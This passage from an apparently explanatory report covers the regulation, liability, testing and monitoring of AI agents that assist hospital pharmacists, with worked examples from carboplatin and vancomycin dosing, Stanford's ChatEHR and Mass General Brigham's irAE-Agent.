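1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
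2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It is meant to let that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, and so not rely primarily on it.

The first condition affects pharmacy more than it seems to. Under it, an agent may read a potassium result or a clinician's written description of a heart tracing, but software that analyses the tracing itself is a device.

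Software that uses repeated blood results is harder to classify. The FDA treats software that analyses a day's series of troponin results (a marker of heart damage) to estimate the size of a heart attack as a device, because the series forms a pattern. But it exempts software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests several intravenous fluids. The doubled creatinine in our carboplatin example came from two tests six days apart, so it looks more like the second case. The FDA describes a continuum between single and continuous measurements, and an agent that tracked vancomycin levels every few hours could be classified either way.

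### How the conditions apply to an agent

| What the agent does | Likely status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the pharmacist a summary with links to the record | Exempt, if the pharmacist can review its basis | The FDA's examples include patient summaries |
| Recommends one changed dose | A device, though the FDA may choose not to enforce the rules | It gives a specific treatment output |
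| Releases an order automatically | Not exempt | No professional reviews the advice first |
| Sends treatment advice to a patient | Not exempt | The user is not a health professional |

Links alone may not be enough for the summary. The FDA recommends that software identify its inputs, point out missing or unexpected data, and describe in plain language how its developers built and tested it. It also expects the inputs to include all material information, so a vancomycin summary that left out that morning's creatinine would not meet this expectation.

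How the FDA treats a recommended dose change depends on how the agent words it and how many reasonable options there are. A list of options, even a ranked one, can meet the third condition, but a single treatment recommendation does not. Since January, though, the FDA has said it does not intend to enforce device rules against a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other condition. Its examples include software that recommends a particular antibiotic.

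This policy would fit the carboplatin patient poorly because reducing the dose to 332 mg is not the only appropriate option. Her oncologist could also repeat the creatinine test or postpone treatment. An agent that listed all three options would be more likely to qualify for the exemption, and would also be more useful. None of the FDA's examples covers a pharmacist adjusting a dose for kidney function.

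Automatic release replaces the pharmacist's judgement, so it does not fit the exemption. The guidance has no example of the automatic verification that many hospitals already use, so the status of simple in-house rules is less clear than that of an agent that decides on treatment.

The exemption's condition about health professionals matters for infusion agents like Advocate Health's, which send messages to patients. A reminder to arrive at nine o'clock is unlikely to count as treatment advice, but a message telling a patient to stop a blood thinner before an infusion would count, and the exemption does not cover it. The FDA might still choose not to enforce its requirements for that software under another policy.

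If a function is a device, its maker takes on further duties. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* lists registration, adverse event reporting and a quality management system among the general controls. Requirements for review before sale depend on whether the device is classed as low, moderate or high risk.

An exempt agent may have had no such review. The exemption depends on the software's purpose and how it presents its advice, not on its error rate, so exempt status is not evidence that the agent is safe.

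### Whether a busy pharmacist can review the basis

The fourth condition is meant to keep the decision with a professional who can disagree. Seeing only "dose appropriate" gives that person no basis for disagreeing. If they can see the weight and creatinine, with the date of each, they can notice that a value is out of date.

*From Prediction to Practice* (Finch, 2026) uses an invented alert to show why the basis matters. The alert puts a patient's chance of fever with low white cells at 28%. A cancer guideline recommends a preventive drug when the risk from the chemotherapy regimen is about 20% or more. That threshold refers to the known risk of a regimen, so an untested model's estimate for one patient does not settle whether to give the drug. A pharmacist can see that only by knowing how the model produced the estimate.

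The FDA accepts that people rely too much on automated suggestions, and says urgency makes this worse because it leaves less time to consider other information. It therefore does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth condition. Its only citation for the claim about urgency is a 2004 conference paper published by an aeronautics institute. The claim is plausible, but one paper is weak evidence for a rule that determines which products need regulation.

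A heavy workload does not make a task clinically urgent. An FDA official explained in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a public briefing in March, that an acute care setting does not by itself make software a device. The first dose of vancomycin for a patient in septic shock is urgent, but a laxative order is not, even if the pharmacist spends only ten seconds on it, the median time at Mayo Clinic. A pharmacist might open one link in ten seconds but could not check a whole summary against the record.

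So an agent can let pharmacists review its advice even if they have no time to do it. The FDA's guidance can be read more strictly, because its examples of exempt software assume that the professional will have "sufficient time and training" to understand the basis of the advice. A supplier that sold an agent for ten-second reviews would then have trouble claiming the exemption. The FDA has not applied this point to pharmacy queues, but a hospital would be unwise to wait until it does.

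The official also confirmed that software built on a language model can meet the fourth condition if it sufficiently enables independent review. The agency does not recommend a specific way to test this with users, but it may ask for such tests if it doubts a product's status.

Some critics think the FDA already asks for too much. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, reports that opponents of the 2022 guidance, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, objected to conditions that arguably had no basis in the statute and held back useful software. The January 2026 revision relaxed the treatment of single recommendations but kept the overall approach.

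### What the FDA is considering for agents

The FDA has no separate rules for agents. On 18 August it asked for comments on a discussion paper about generative AI, which produces text or images. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says that the paper is not guidance and changes no policy.

The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI-enabled medical devices proposes judging risk on two scales, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). One runs from giving information to acting autonomously, and the other measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output. This would suit pharmacy better than a scale of autonomy alone, because even a wrong summary can be dangerous when the drug is carboplatin. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion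 Paper* (2026), from a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, reports that the paper places advice on adjusting a patient's long-acting insulin high on this risk grid even though the software only informs. The tests it suggests would cover dosing by weight and kidney function, unit conversions, and human checkpoints before an agent does something irreversible.

The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product reaches the market in return for closer monitoring afterwards, and opinion is divided. Innolitics supports the idea because a study before launch tests only one version of a product, whereas monitoring can detect faults that appear later. This argument supports monitoring more strongly than it supports launching with less evidence, since monitoring usually finds a fault only after patients have been exposed to it.

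Covington points out that the paper does not settle which functions are devices, which is what a hospital with a pharmacy agent most needs to know. Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the FDA received hundreds of comments. The agency aims to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

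### Hospital rules, state law and voluntary advice

Medicare's conditions bind any hospital that takes part in the programme, whatever the FDA decides about the hospital's software. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Condition of participation* (2020), a registered pharmacist must run the hospital's pharmacy. A hospital that only stores drugs needs a competent person to supervise the storage area. The regulation also makes the medical staff responsible for policies that minimise drug errors, a task they may delegate to the pharmacy service. A hospital that lets an agent prepare orders for verification therefore needs people who can answer for how the agent prepares them, even if it bought the agent from a supplier.

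The same regulation requires hospitals to give professional staff information on drug interactions, side effects, dosage and routes of administration (FindLaw, *Condition of participation*), which an agent could help provide. For infusion units, a companion rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Condition of participation* (2021), requires a registered nurse to provide or supervise nursing services. An agent can collect blood counts before a visit, but a nurse must still supervise the nursing work that follows.

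These regulations do not mention language models. The expectation that a pharmacist reviews nearly every order before the first dose comes from CMS's manual for its inspectors. The manual interprets the regulation and is not a statute, but a hospital that ignores it risks being cited at inspection.

State law can be stricter than federal law. States license pharmacists and pharmacies, and decide which tasks a pharmacist must perform in person and which a technician or machine may take over. These rules vary, so a health system that operates in several states may be allowed to use the same agent differently in each. Software that is exempt from federal device rules still may not do work that a state reserves for pharmacists.

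Hospitals have strong reasons to meet the Joint Commission's accreditation standards, even though the standards are not law, because accreditation can serve as proof that a hospital satisfies Medicare's conditions. In September 2025 the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, jointly published guidance on the responsible use of AI, which is separate from the accreditation standards. It covers governance, privacy, data security, monitoring, bias, staff training and confidential reporting of safety events. Because the guidance is voluntary, following it gives a hospital some evidence of good practice but no legal protection.

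### The European Union

Europe's Medical Device Regulation treats software as a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as informing the treatment of a particular patient. Unlike American law, European law has no exemption for advice that a clinician can check. A program that warns that a patient's dose is too high is usually a device, while one that only stores or retrieves records usually isn't. A pharmacy summary could be either, depending on whether it only gathers entries or selects and interprets them to guide treatment.

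Most software that informs treatment decisions is in class IIa or higher, so an outside body has to assess it. The need for that assessment normally also makes a medical device with AI a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act. In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's high-risk duties for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, by a year to 2 August 2028. The duties apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that triage emergency patients.

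The Act's rules on human oversight require makers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither duty requires a pharmacist to approve every output, but a hospital that told its pharmacists to clear outputs faster than they could read them would struggle to show that they were overseeing the system.

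### The case for grading control by risk

Pharmacists' organisations, including the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists, want pharmacists to help validate, introduce and oversee AI that affects medicines. Finch goes further on chemotherapy and argues that an algorithm should not by itself reduce a cancer drug's dose or stop immunotherapy. Finch also wants pharmacists to record the software's prediction, the evidence for and against it, and why the team accepted or rejected the advice.

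Zavaleta-Monestel, Castro-Gamboa and Mora-Jiménez (2026), at a hospital in Costa Rica, make the fullest proposal in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone*. They would sort each use of an agent by how severe and reversible the possible harm is, and how hard the treatment is to monitor. Summarising a medication history or spotting a missing test would count as lower risk. Starting a treatment, changing a dose, choosing an antibiotic or stopping a drug would need approval from both a pharmacist and a prescriber. Missing data or a failed check would halt the process until somebody resolved the problem. They describe the scheme as their own proposal, which nobody has yet validated in practice.

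Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues begin their argument against autonomous prescribing with the limits of tests. They discuss AMIE, a conversational system that outperformed primary care doctors on the harder questions of a drug exam, and MIRA, an agent that ordered tests and prescribed drugs in a simulated record. An order can follow the guidelines and still be wrong for a particular hospital or patient, because the drug is out of stock, the patient already takes something equivalent, or nobody can do the monitoring it needs. MIRA's reviewers found three cases of duplicate treatment, though they judged each clinically reasonable, and MIRA made more errors in the route of administration than in any other field. The paper warns that small weaknesses like these could matter when an agent repeats them across many patients.

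The proposal calls for reviewers to have enough time, the relevant information, and the hospital's support when they overrule the software. It does not treat adding a person as enough, because "human-in-the-loop" can mean anything from a click to an independent assessment. These conditions are the most useful part of the proposal because they would require the hospital to provide the pharmacist's time before it switches the agent on.

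Sorting by task rates summaries as lower risk, but an omission in a summary can also lead to an overdose. The paper names chemotherapy, antibiotics, anticoagulants and insulin among the treatments that need stricter control. A hospital that adopted the scheme should apply that list to summaries as well as recommendations.

The best objection to such caution is that it also harms patients. Pharmacists working without AI miss many errors, and some hospitals have no pharmacist at night. In its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, warns that a framework poorly calibrated "in either direction" could keep beneficial tools from patients. The Chamber's members include companies that would sell such tools, but that interest does not make the argument wrong.

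The effect of a delay on patients depends on figures that hospitals rarely have, and without them neither supporters nor opponents of delay can claim to be protecting patients. In the earlier example, pharmacists missed 12 serious problems per 1,000 orders without an agent. With one, they missed 6 when they reviewed its summaries carefully and 14 when they reviewed them less carefully. For a hospital that verifies 1,000 orders a day, waiting a year to use the agent would therefore mean about 2,190 more missed problems if its pharmacists would have reviewed the summaries carefully, and about 730 fewer if they would not.

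The reply supports earlier use of assisted review, which Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues would allow under supervision, much more strongly than it supports autonomous prescribing. A hospital can get much of the benefit of faster searching while a pharmacist still decides. The case for autonomous prescribing is stronger where no pharmacist or prescriber is available in time, because always requiring two signatures could do harm there.

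### Who answers for an error

Suppose a hospital builds its own agent on a supplier's platform, as Epic's Agent Factory allows. The agent's vancomycin summary omits a rising creatinine, a pharmacist approves the dose, and the patient's kidneys fail. At least four parties contributed: the pharmacist, the hospital that wrote the agent's instructions, the company that runs the platform, and the developer of the language model.

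The hospital and the pharmacist are the most exposed to liability. In American negligence cases, courts generally consider whether a professional took reasonable care, and a hospital is usually liable for its employees' mistakes at work. The hospital may also be at fault itself if it wrote poor instructions or never tested the agent. A contract can settle whether the supplier repays the hospital, but it does not normally stop the patient from suing the hospital.

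It is less clear what reasonable care means for a pharmacist who relied on a summary the hospital told staff to use. A patient's lawyer could argue that the pharmacist could have opened the creatinine result with one click. The pharmacist could answer that the hospital introduced the agent so that staff would not have to search the whole record, and set the workload accordingly. If courts expect pharmacists to repeat every search, the agent saves no time, but if they excuse any reliance on it, pharmacists have no legal reason to check its summaries.

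Device law does not settle the supplier's share of responsibility either. According to Covington, the FDA's position in its discussion paper is that the manufacturer of a finished device should evaluate that device, and that an evaluation of the underlying model is not a substitute. That works when one company sells a finished product. When a hospital adds its own instructions and data to a supplier's platform, either could have introduced a fault, and it is uncertain which of them the FDA would regard as the manufacturer if the agent turned out to be a device. A change to the language model could also alter the agent's behaviour even if neither the hospital nor the supplier had edited the agent. The FDA has asked whether contracts or technical controls could help manufacturers detect such changes.

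Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues argue that the health system and the professionals who authorise treatment should remain accountable, but that a hospital should hold pharmacists responsible for an agent only if they can see its performance data and have the power to restrict it or switch it off. They also want each output stored with its time, the software version and the patient data available then, separately from the professional's decision. Without those records, an investigator could not tell whether the agent left out a creatinine result that was available or wrote its summary before the result arrived.

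## The evidence a hospital should have before and after switching an agent on

A hospital that is responsible for an agent's errors needs to know how often the agent makes them, but published research rarely includes that figure. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 557 studies of medical agents and found that most of the evidence still comes from public benchmarks, simulations, old data and small expert panels. Hospitals therefore have to do much of the testing themselves.

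### Six tests and what each can show

Researchers have long proposed testing medical AI in phases, as companies test drugs. Park, Jackson and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine*, set out one such framework. For an agent that prepares orders or infusion charts, a hospital could use six tests:

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
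| Replay of past cases | Accuracy against known answers | Faults in live data, or how staff react | Published frameworks |
| Planted errors, by type of failure | Which failures the agent, checker or pharmacist misses | How often those failures occur | Synthesis |
| Silent mode on live cases | Performance on the hospital's current patients and data | Any effect on decisions or workload | Published frameworks |
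| Supervised pilot | How staff use the output | Rare harm | Published frameworks; the second reader described below is synthesis |
| Staggered or randomised rollout | Whether errors fall compared with usual practice | Very rare harm, or the effect of later versions | Published trial designs; their use here is synthesis |
| Continued monitoring | Whether performance changes | Why it changed, without further investigation | Published frameworks; most thresholds are unproven |

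Items labeled "synthesis" follow from the experiments on checkers and pharmacists but don't appear to be in any published guidance for pharmacy agents. The same is true of the order of the tests.

Replaying old charts through an agent takes little effort, but each chart has to show only what had been recorded at the time. If someone replays our carboplatin patient's Monday evening from her full record, the agent will see Tuesday's creatinine of 1.6. The test would then hide the agent's failure to check again on Tuesday. A better test replays the chart twice, once as it stood on Monday evening and once as it stood just before the infusion.

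A system that does well on old data may still fail in a real clinic. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* describes an eye-screening system that matched specialists on past images but failed in Thailand, where poor lighting and slow internet connections made it reject images or time out.

A hospital can test the agent by planting errors in the record, such as a superseded protocol. It can also test the checker and the pharmacist by planting errors in the agent's output, such as a missing hepatitis B result. It needs enough examples of each type of failure to report separate results, and unaltered copies of the same charts to count false alarms.

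The next step is to run the agent in silent mode. According to *High Time for Pathology AI*, this can reveal delays, incompatible data and ways the system may fail, but can't directly show that the system saves staff time. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, a radiology team in Britain's National Health Service used silent-mode results to configure its system and prepare its safety case.

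Somebody still has to decide the right answer for each silent case. Mayo Clinic used its pharmacists' decisions, but pharmacists miss errors too. A hospital should therefore have a second pharmacist read the full record for a sample of cases without seeing the agent's answer or the first pharmacist's.

Silent mode also tests an agent less completely than it tests a single-answer system. If the agent requests a repeat creatinine test, nobody draws the blood, so the hospital never learns what the agent would have done with the result.

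*Clinical AI Beyond Development* notes that no formal guidance for silent trials exists yet. The University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* reports that an international group, Project CANAIRI, is writing some, and that its leader would like silent trials to become mandatory.

In a supervised pilot, a few pharmacists work from the agent's summaries while a second pharmacist checks each order against the full record before release. The hospital can then see whether the first pharmacist still opens the record and what they miss. The second check takes too much time to continue for long, but it is worth doing in the pilot because this is the first test in which an omission from the agent's summary can mislead someone.

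In a staggered rollout, also called a stepped-wedge design, every ward eventually gets the agent, in random sequence. The hospital compares wards that have it with wards still waiting, and each ward with its own earlier results. Randomising individual medication orders would work less well, because a pharmacist who gets used to the agent's summaries may start to read the record differently even for orders that don't have one.

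### What to count

A hospital should define its measures before it sees any results:

| Measure | How to count it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors reaching the patient | Errors that harmed the patient or plausibly could have, per 1,000 orders | Staff report only the errors they notice |
| Errors caught, and by whom | Separate counts for the checker, pharmacist, nurse and patient | More catches by nurses may mean pharmacists are missing more |
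| Omissions | Important facts missing from the output, as a share of those in the record | A count of false statements leaves them out |
| Run-to-run consistency | Share of unchanged charts on which five runs report the same critical facts | An agent can be consistently wrong |
| Delay | Time from order to verification, and from order to first dose | Faster verification may not bring the drug any sooner |
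| Workload | Staff minutes per order, including corrections and upkeep | Time saved in the pharmacy may reappear in the IT department |
| Results by drug class and patient group | All the measures above, for example for chemotherapy, children or patients with kidney disease | Small groups leave a lot of uncertainty |

Run-to-run consistency needs its own test because the pharmacist sees only one run per chart, and a single run can make an agent look more reliable than it is. If an agent processes each chart five times and includes the latest creatinine in 95% of runs, and the runs are independent, all five runs will include it for only about 77% of charts.

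### Grading errors by harm

Hospitals can grade medication errors with an index from the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention, or NCC MERP. The council saw the need for a standard scale in 1996 and last revised its index in October 2022. The current version, NCC MERP (2022), has nine categories:

| Category | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Circumstances could have caused an error | A summary lists an old creatinine, but the order is correct |
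| B | An error did not reach the patient | A pharmacist stops a double dose |
| C | It reached the patient without harm | A patient takes an extra laxative with no ill effect |
| D | The patient needed monitoring to confirm there was no harm, or treatment to prevent it | Extra blood tests after too much vancomycin are normal |
| E | It may have contributed to temporary harm that needed treatment | The overdose causes a rash that needs medication |
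| F | It may have contributed to temporary harm that led to a hospital stay or prolonged one | The Swedish patient who received three times the planned etoposide |
| G | It may have contributed to permanent harm | The Swedish patient who became deaf after too much cisplatin |
| H | The patient needed treatment to stay alive | Staff restart a patient's heart after a potassium overdose |
| I | It may have contributed to death | The cyclophosphamide overdose that preceded Betsy Lehman's death |

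NCC MERP groups categories B to D as errors without harm and E to H as errors with harm. Category B covers errors that don't reach the patient, but the council counts an "error of omission", such as never giving a prescribed antibiotic, as one that does. If an agent leaves something out of a summary but the order is still right, the omission belongs in category A. Otherwise, its category depends on what happened to the order.

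The index grades errors by their outcomes, so luck affects the result. The same carboplatin overdose might leave one patient unharmed and put another in hospital. Planted errors never reach a patient, so the index can't be used to separate trivial ones from potentially deadly ones. A hospital should also have pharmacists rate how much harm each error could plausibly have caused, without knowing whether the agent was involved. "Serious" could then mean any error in categories E to I, plus any other that could plausibly have caused that level of harm.

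Reviewers may also disagree about the category. In *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* (2007), researchers asked users of an error database to grade 27 scenarios and acknowledged that people could interpret some categories as substantially similar. Two reviewers should grade each serious case independently, and a third should settle any disagreements.

### What a run of clean cases proves

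Suppose a hospital checks *n* summaries and finds no serious error. If the true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of that happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

If an agent handles 3,000 cases without a serious error, the upper limit on its serious error rate is about 1 in 1,000. With 300 such cases, the limit is 1 in 100. If one serious error turns up, the hospital needs about 4,750 cases to support a limit of 1 in 1,000.

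Even that limit is less reassuring than it sounds. A hospital that verifies 1,000 orders a day could still have one serious error every day. The limit also depends on three assumptions that hospitals can easily get wrong:

- The cases have to be independent. Ten orders each for 300 patients are not 3,000 separate tests if one wrong weight can affect all ten.
- Someone has to check every case fully. If reviewers find only half of the serious errors, 3,000 apparently clean cases support only "below 1 in 500".
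- The cases have to represent the patients who matter. If only 60 of the 3,000 involved chemotherapy, the upper limit for chemotherapy is 5%.

Without a number of cases, ECU Health's claim of no hallucinations can't support any such limit.

At ten minutes per chart, checking 3,000 would take 500 hours, or about three months of one pharmacist's time.

### How many orders a fair comparison needs

Clean cases put a limit on the agent's error rate, but they can't show that patients are better off with it. That takes a comparison. Suppose serious errors reach 0.5% of patients' orders under usual practice, and the hospital hopes to halve that to 0.25%. The number of orders needed in each arm is

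*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ is 0.005 and *p*₂ is 0.0025. The answer is about 9,400 orders per arm. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a trial of a useless agent would wrongly find a difference about one time in 20. The 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning that a trial of an agent that really halves errors would detect it four times in five. With 9,400 orders in each arm, the hospital would expect about 47 serious errors without the agent and 24 with it.

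The calculation assumes independent orders, but orders that the same pharmacist checks tend to turn out alike. To allow for this, multiply the total by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*,

where *m* is the number of orders per pharmacist and *ρ* measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1. If each pharmacist checks 200 orders and *ρ* is only 0.005, the multiplier is almost 2, and each arm needs about 18,800 orders from 94 pharmacists. Having each pharmacist check more orders soon stops helping, because at this value of *ρ* one pharmacist's orders can never count for more than 200 independent ones.

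Few hospitals have 188 pharmacists available for a trial. A staggered rollout can need fewer, because each pharmacist works first without the agent and then with it. But other conditions, such as staffing or the drugs in use, also change over time, and the analysis has to separate their effects from the agent's. Several hospitals could also run a trial together. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of surgical AI, reaches a similar conclusion about rare surgical injuries.

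A single hospital can study a common problem more easily than a rare one. Detecting a fall in important omissions from 5% to 2.5% would take about 900 orders per arm, before allowing for similarity between orders. The surgical review warns against assuming that fewer omissions will mean fewer injuries, but a hospital that finds no fall in omissions has little reason to expect a fall in harm. Reviewers need to check both arms equally closely, or the arm they check more closely will seem to have more errors.

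### Stanford's ChatEHR

Stanford Medicine has published some of the most useful figures on live use. Its ChatEHR system lets staff ask a language model questions about a patient's whole record and runs fixed tasks that Stanford calls automations. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes how Stanford tested the system.

Results in small pilots varied widely between tasks, and a good result in one department evidently didn't predict the result in another. In a test with 29 patients and three physicians, an automation that summarised records before visits to an ear, nose and throat clinic produced usable summaries two-thirds of the time. Another automation drafted end-of-shift summaries for nurses, and only one in eight was usable.

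The chat tool had 15 test users in January 2025 and about 150 by June. Stanford's leaders reviewed the findings in August and released the tool to physicians and some other clinicians on 9 September. By the time of the paper, 1,075 people had completed the training and become routine users, and the tool had handled over 23,000 sessions.

Before the release, summaries contained an average of 2.49 unsupported claims. A sample of 719 summaries from after the release averaged 2.33, of which 0.73 were hallucinations and 1.60 were inaccuracies, meaning claims that contradicted the record. If that sample was typical, users received roughly 16,500 unsupported claims in 12 weeks. Only about 5% of users gave feedback on the tool's answers, so a hospital that relied on complaints would learn about few of these errors.

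The figures have two weaknesses. A language model did the counting by comparing each part of a summary with passages that software had retrieved from the record. If the software didn't retrieve the right passage, the model could have counted a true claim as unsupported. More importantly for pharmacy, the method doesn't measure omissions, so a vancomycin summary that never mentioned kidney function could get a perfect score.

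Stanford monitors whether the system runs without technical errors, whether its answers are accurate, and whether anyone benefits. For each automation, clinicians agree on correct answers for a set of cases, and staff rerun the set when a supplier updates or withdraws the model. They also periodically extract some of the same patients' data again, which can reveal a broken connection that a test on saved data would miss.

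Clinicians agreed with 81% of the suggestions from an automation that looks for patients who may be suitable for hospice care. But they gave feedback only on patients the automation had flagged, so the figure can't show how many suitable patients it missed.

Shah and colleagues warn that users may check less as they get used to the tool, and recommend tracking how often users open the source documents. A pharmacy could do this easily. For example, if pharmacists once opened the laboratory results for 80% of vancomycin orders and now open them for 30%, the hospital has a warning, possibly before any patient is harmed.

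### The field manual from Mass General Brigham

Mass General Brigham tested its "irAE-Agent" on a narrower task, checking cancer patients' notes every day for side effects of immunotherapy, which can make the immune system attack healthy organs. *A Field Guide to Deploying AI Agents in Clinical Practice* (Gallifant, Kellogg and colleagues, 2025) draws on that experience and on interviews with 21 people involved in the project.

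The team spent about six months having two people label each note, with oncologists settling disagreements. Research coordinators then used the agent to help build research datasets from past cases, before it ran in silent mode for three months. The team had set minimum scores in advance and compared them with results from a 12-week study on new patients:

| Measure | Minimum | Result |
|---|---|---|
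| F1 score for detecting any side effect | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Share of alerts that were right | 80% | 92% |
| Median time to alert | Under 2 days | 24 hours |
| Share of notes on which a human reviewer disagreed | Under 10% | 2% |

Setting the minimum scores first meant nobody could lower the standard after a disappointing result. But those minimums suited the agent's purpose of finding patients for a research collection within 96 hours. In the earlier test on past notes, its sensitivity was 84%, so it missed about one side effect in six. It also read from a database that updated only about every 24 to 36 hours. That is frequent enough for a research register, but an agent preparing our carboplatin patient's chart from such a database could easily miss Tuesday's creatinine.

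Less than 20% of the team's effort went into the prompts and the model, and the rest went into connecting data, testing, costs, monitoring and governance. Running the agent cost only about $2 per 100 notes, so a hospital that budgets mainly for software will probably underestimate the cost of testing the agent.

### Why a change means new tests

The evidence a hospital collects applies to one version of an agent working with one set of data. Four kinds of change can make it out of date:

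- A new model may respond differently to the same prompt, even if it scores better on average.
- A new prompt that asks for shorter summaries may drop a fact that pharmacists relied on.
- A new protocol changes the right answers. If an oncologist lowers the carboplatin target from 6 to 5, the old answer key will mark correct doses as wrong.
- A new drug on the hospital's list may have no required checks yet, so the agent may treat a missing laboratory result as normal.

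Suppliers sometimes update a model without telling anyone. Gallifant and colleagues warn that such updates can invalidate earlier safety evidence, and recommend locking the model to the exact version in use. They also recommend rerunning the full set of labelled cases for every new model, and accepting it only if the main scores stay within three percentage points of their previous values and human reviewers flag no more hallucinations or unsafe content than before. A hospital's contract should also require the supplier to announce changes in advance.

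To retest an agent after a change, a hospital can run the old and new versions on the same 3,000 charts and have pharmacists read only those where the critical facts differ. If the facts differ on 4% of charts, pharmacists read 120. This comparison won't reveal errors that both versions make, but the change didn't cause those. The hospital should then repeat the test with planted errors and briefly run the new version in silent mode.

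Performance can also drift even when nobody has changed the agent, for example because doctors start using a new note template. Gallifant and colleagues propose weekly tests on the labelled cases and a daily human check of 20 notes. A 5% relative fall in the F1 score, or a 10-point rise in disagreement between people and the model, would trigger an alert. The team has not yet evaluated these thresholds.

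These thresholds would also be too coarse to detect a rise in serious medication errors. If the rate of serious errors doubled from 0.5% to 1%, reviewers checking 20 notes a day, or 140 a week, would expect to find 1.4 a week instead of 0.7, and neither alert would go off. Such thresholds are better at catching a sudden failure, such as a broken data connection, than a slow rise in rare errors.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for monitoring after release. It argues that hospitals should treat monitoring as formal statistical testing. One reason to agree is that repeated tests produce false alarms. A hospital that tests every week at the 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing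 has changed. Staff who have investigated several false alarms may ignore a real problem.

### When to stop, and what to do without the agent

Before anyone depends on the agent, a hospital should decide what would make it switch the agent off. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) recommends defining failure in advance and planning how to remove a failing system safely, including when its supplier goes out of business. Where monitoring isn't possible, it suggests approving a system only for a short period, after which the hospital must test it again.

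The framework gives no thresholds for pharmacy. A reasonable set of rules, which nobody has tested, would be:

- Switch the agent off at once if it mixes up two patients, acts without permission, or contributes to an error in categories E to I. Restart it only after an investigation.
- Suspend it for one drug class if a weekly check finds too many serious errors in that class.
- Return to the previous version if a new one fails any test the old one passed.
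- Stop using it if the hospital can no longer find the staff to check a sample of its work.

Suppose the hospital accepts serious errors in 0.5% of summaries, fully checks 200 summaries a week, and treats four or more serious errors in a week as over the limit. At the accepted rate, it would expect one error a week and would find four or more by chance in about 2% of weeks, or about once a year. If the true rate rose to 2.5%, the hospital would find four or more in about three weeks out of four. At 1.5%, it would do so in only about one week in three, so it should also watch the total over several weeks.

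The agent will also be unavailable sometimes, and pharmacists have to be able to work without it. If managers have cut staff because the agent saves time, an outage will leave too few people to read the records. Regular shifts without the agent would keep pharmacists in practice and show whether staffing is adequate. They would also let the hospital keep comparing work done with the agent to work done without it.

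A partial outage could be more dangerous than a complete one. If the connection to the laboratory fails overnight, the agent may keep writing fluent summaries from yesterday's results. The software should check the age of each data source and, if one is too old, show a clear warning instead of a summary so that the pharmacist knows to open the record.

### Whether all this is too slow for a summary

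Supporters of faster adoption can fairly argue that no hospital will run a trial with 18,800 orders in each arm for a tool that writes summaries. The model would be out of date by the time the trial ended, and pharmacists would meanwhile have missed errors that the tool might have caught. A pharmacist can also ignore a poor summary and open the record. Stanford went from its first test users to general release in about eight months without a randomised trial, and might have learned less if it had waited for one.

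This argument is convincing for the large trial but not for the earlier tests. A hospital can replay old charts and test the agent with planted errors in a few weeks, and Mayo compared its rules with pharmacists on more than 13,000 live orders in five days. A staggered rollout doesn't have to delay anything either, because few hospitals switch on every ward on the same day, and choosing the order at random takes almost no extra work.

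It is also wrong to assume that every summary is low-risk. In their table of which uses suit which level of computing and staffing, Gallifant and colleagues advise against inpatient summaries at hospitals with only basic infrastructure. The surgical review proposes a better principle, which is that evidence should become stronger as the software's output gets closer to an irreversible action. In a pharmacy, the danger of the drug should count as well:

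| What the agent may do | Evidence before use | Evidence after use begins |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise records for low-risk drugs | Replay, planted errors and a few weeks in silent mode | Regular checks of a sample |
| Summarise records for high-risk drugs, such as chemotherapy or vancomycin | The same, plus a supervised pilot and about 3,000 fully checked cases involving those drugs | Staggered rollout, with weekly checks |
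| Draft orders for a pharmacist or prescriber to approve | The same, plus tests of every action it can take | Randomised comparison with usual practice |
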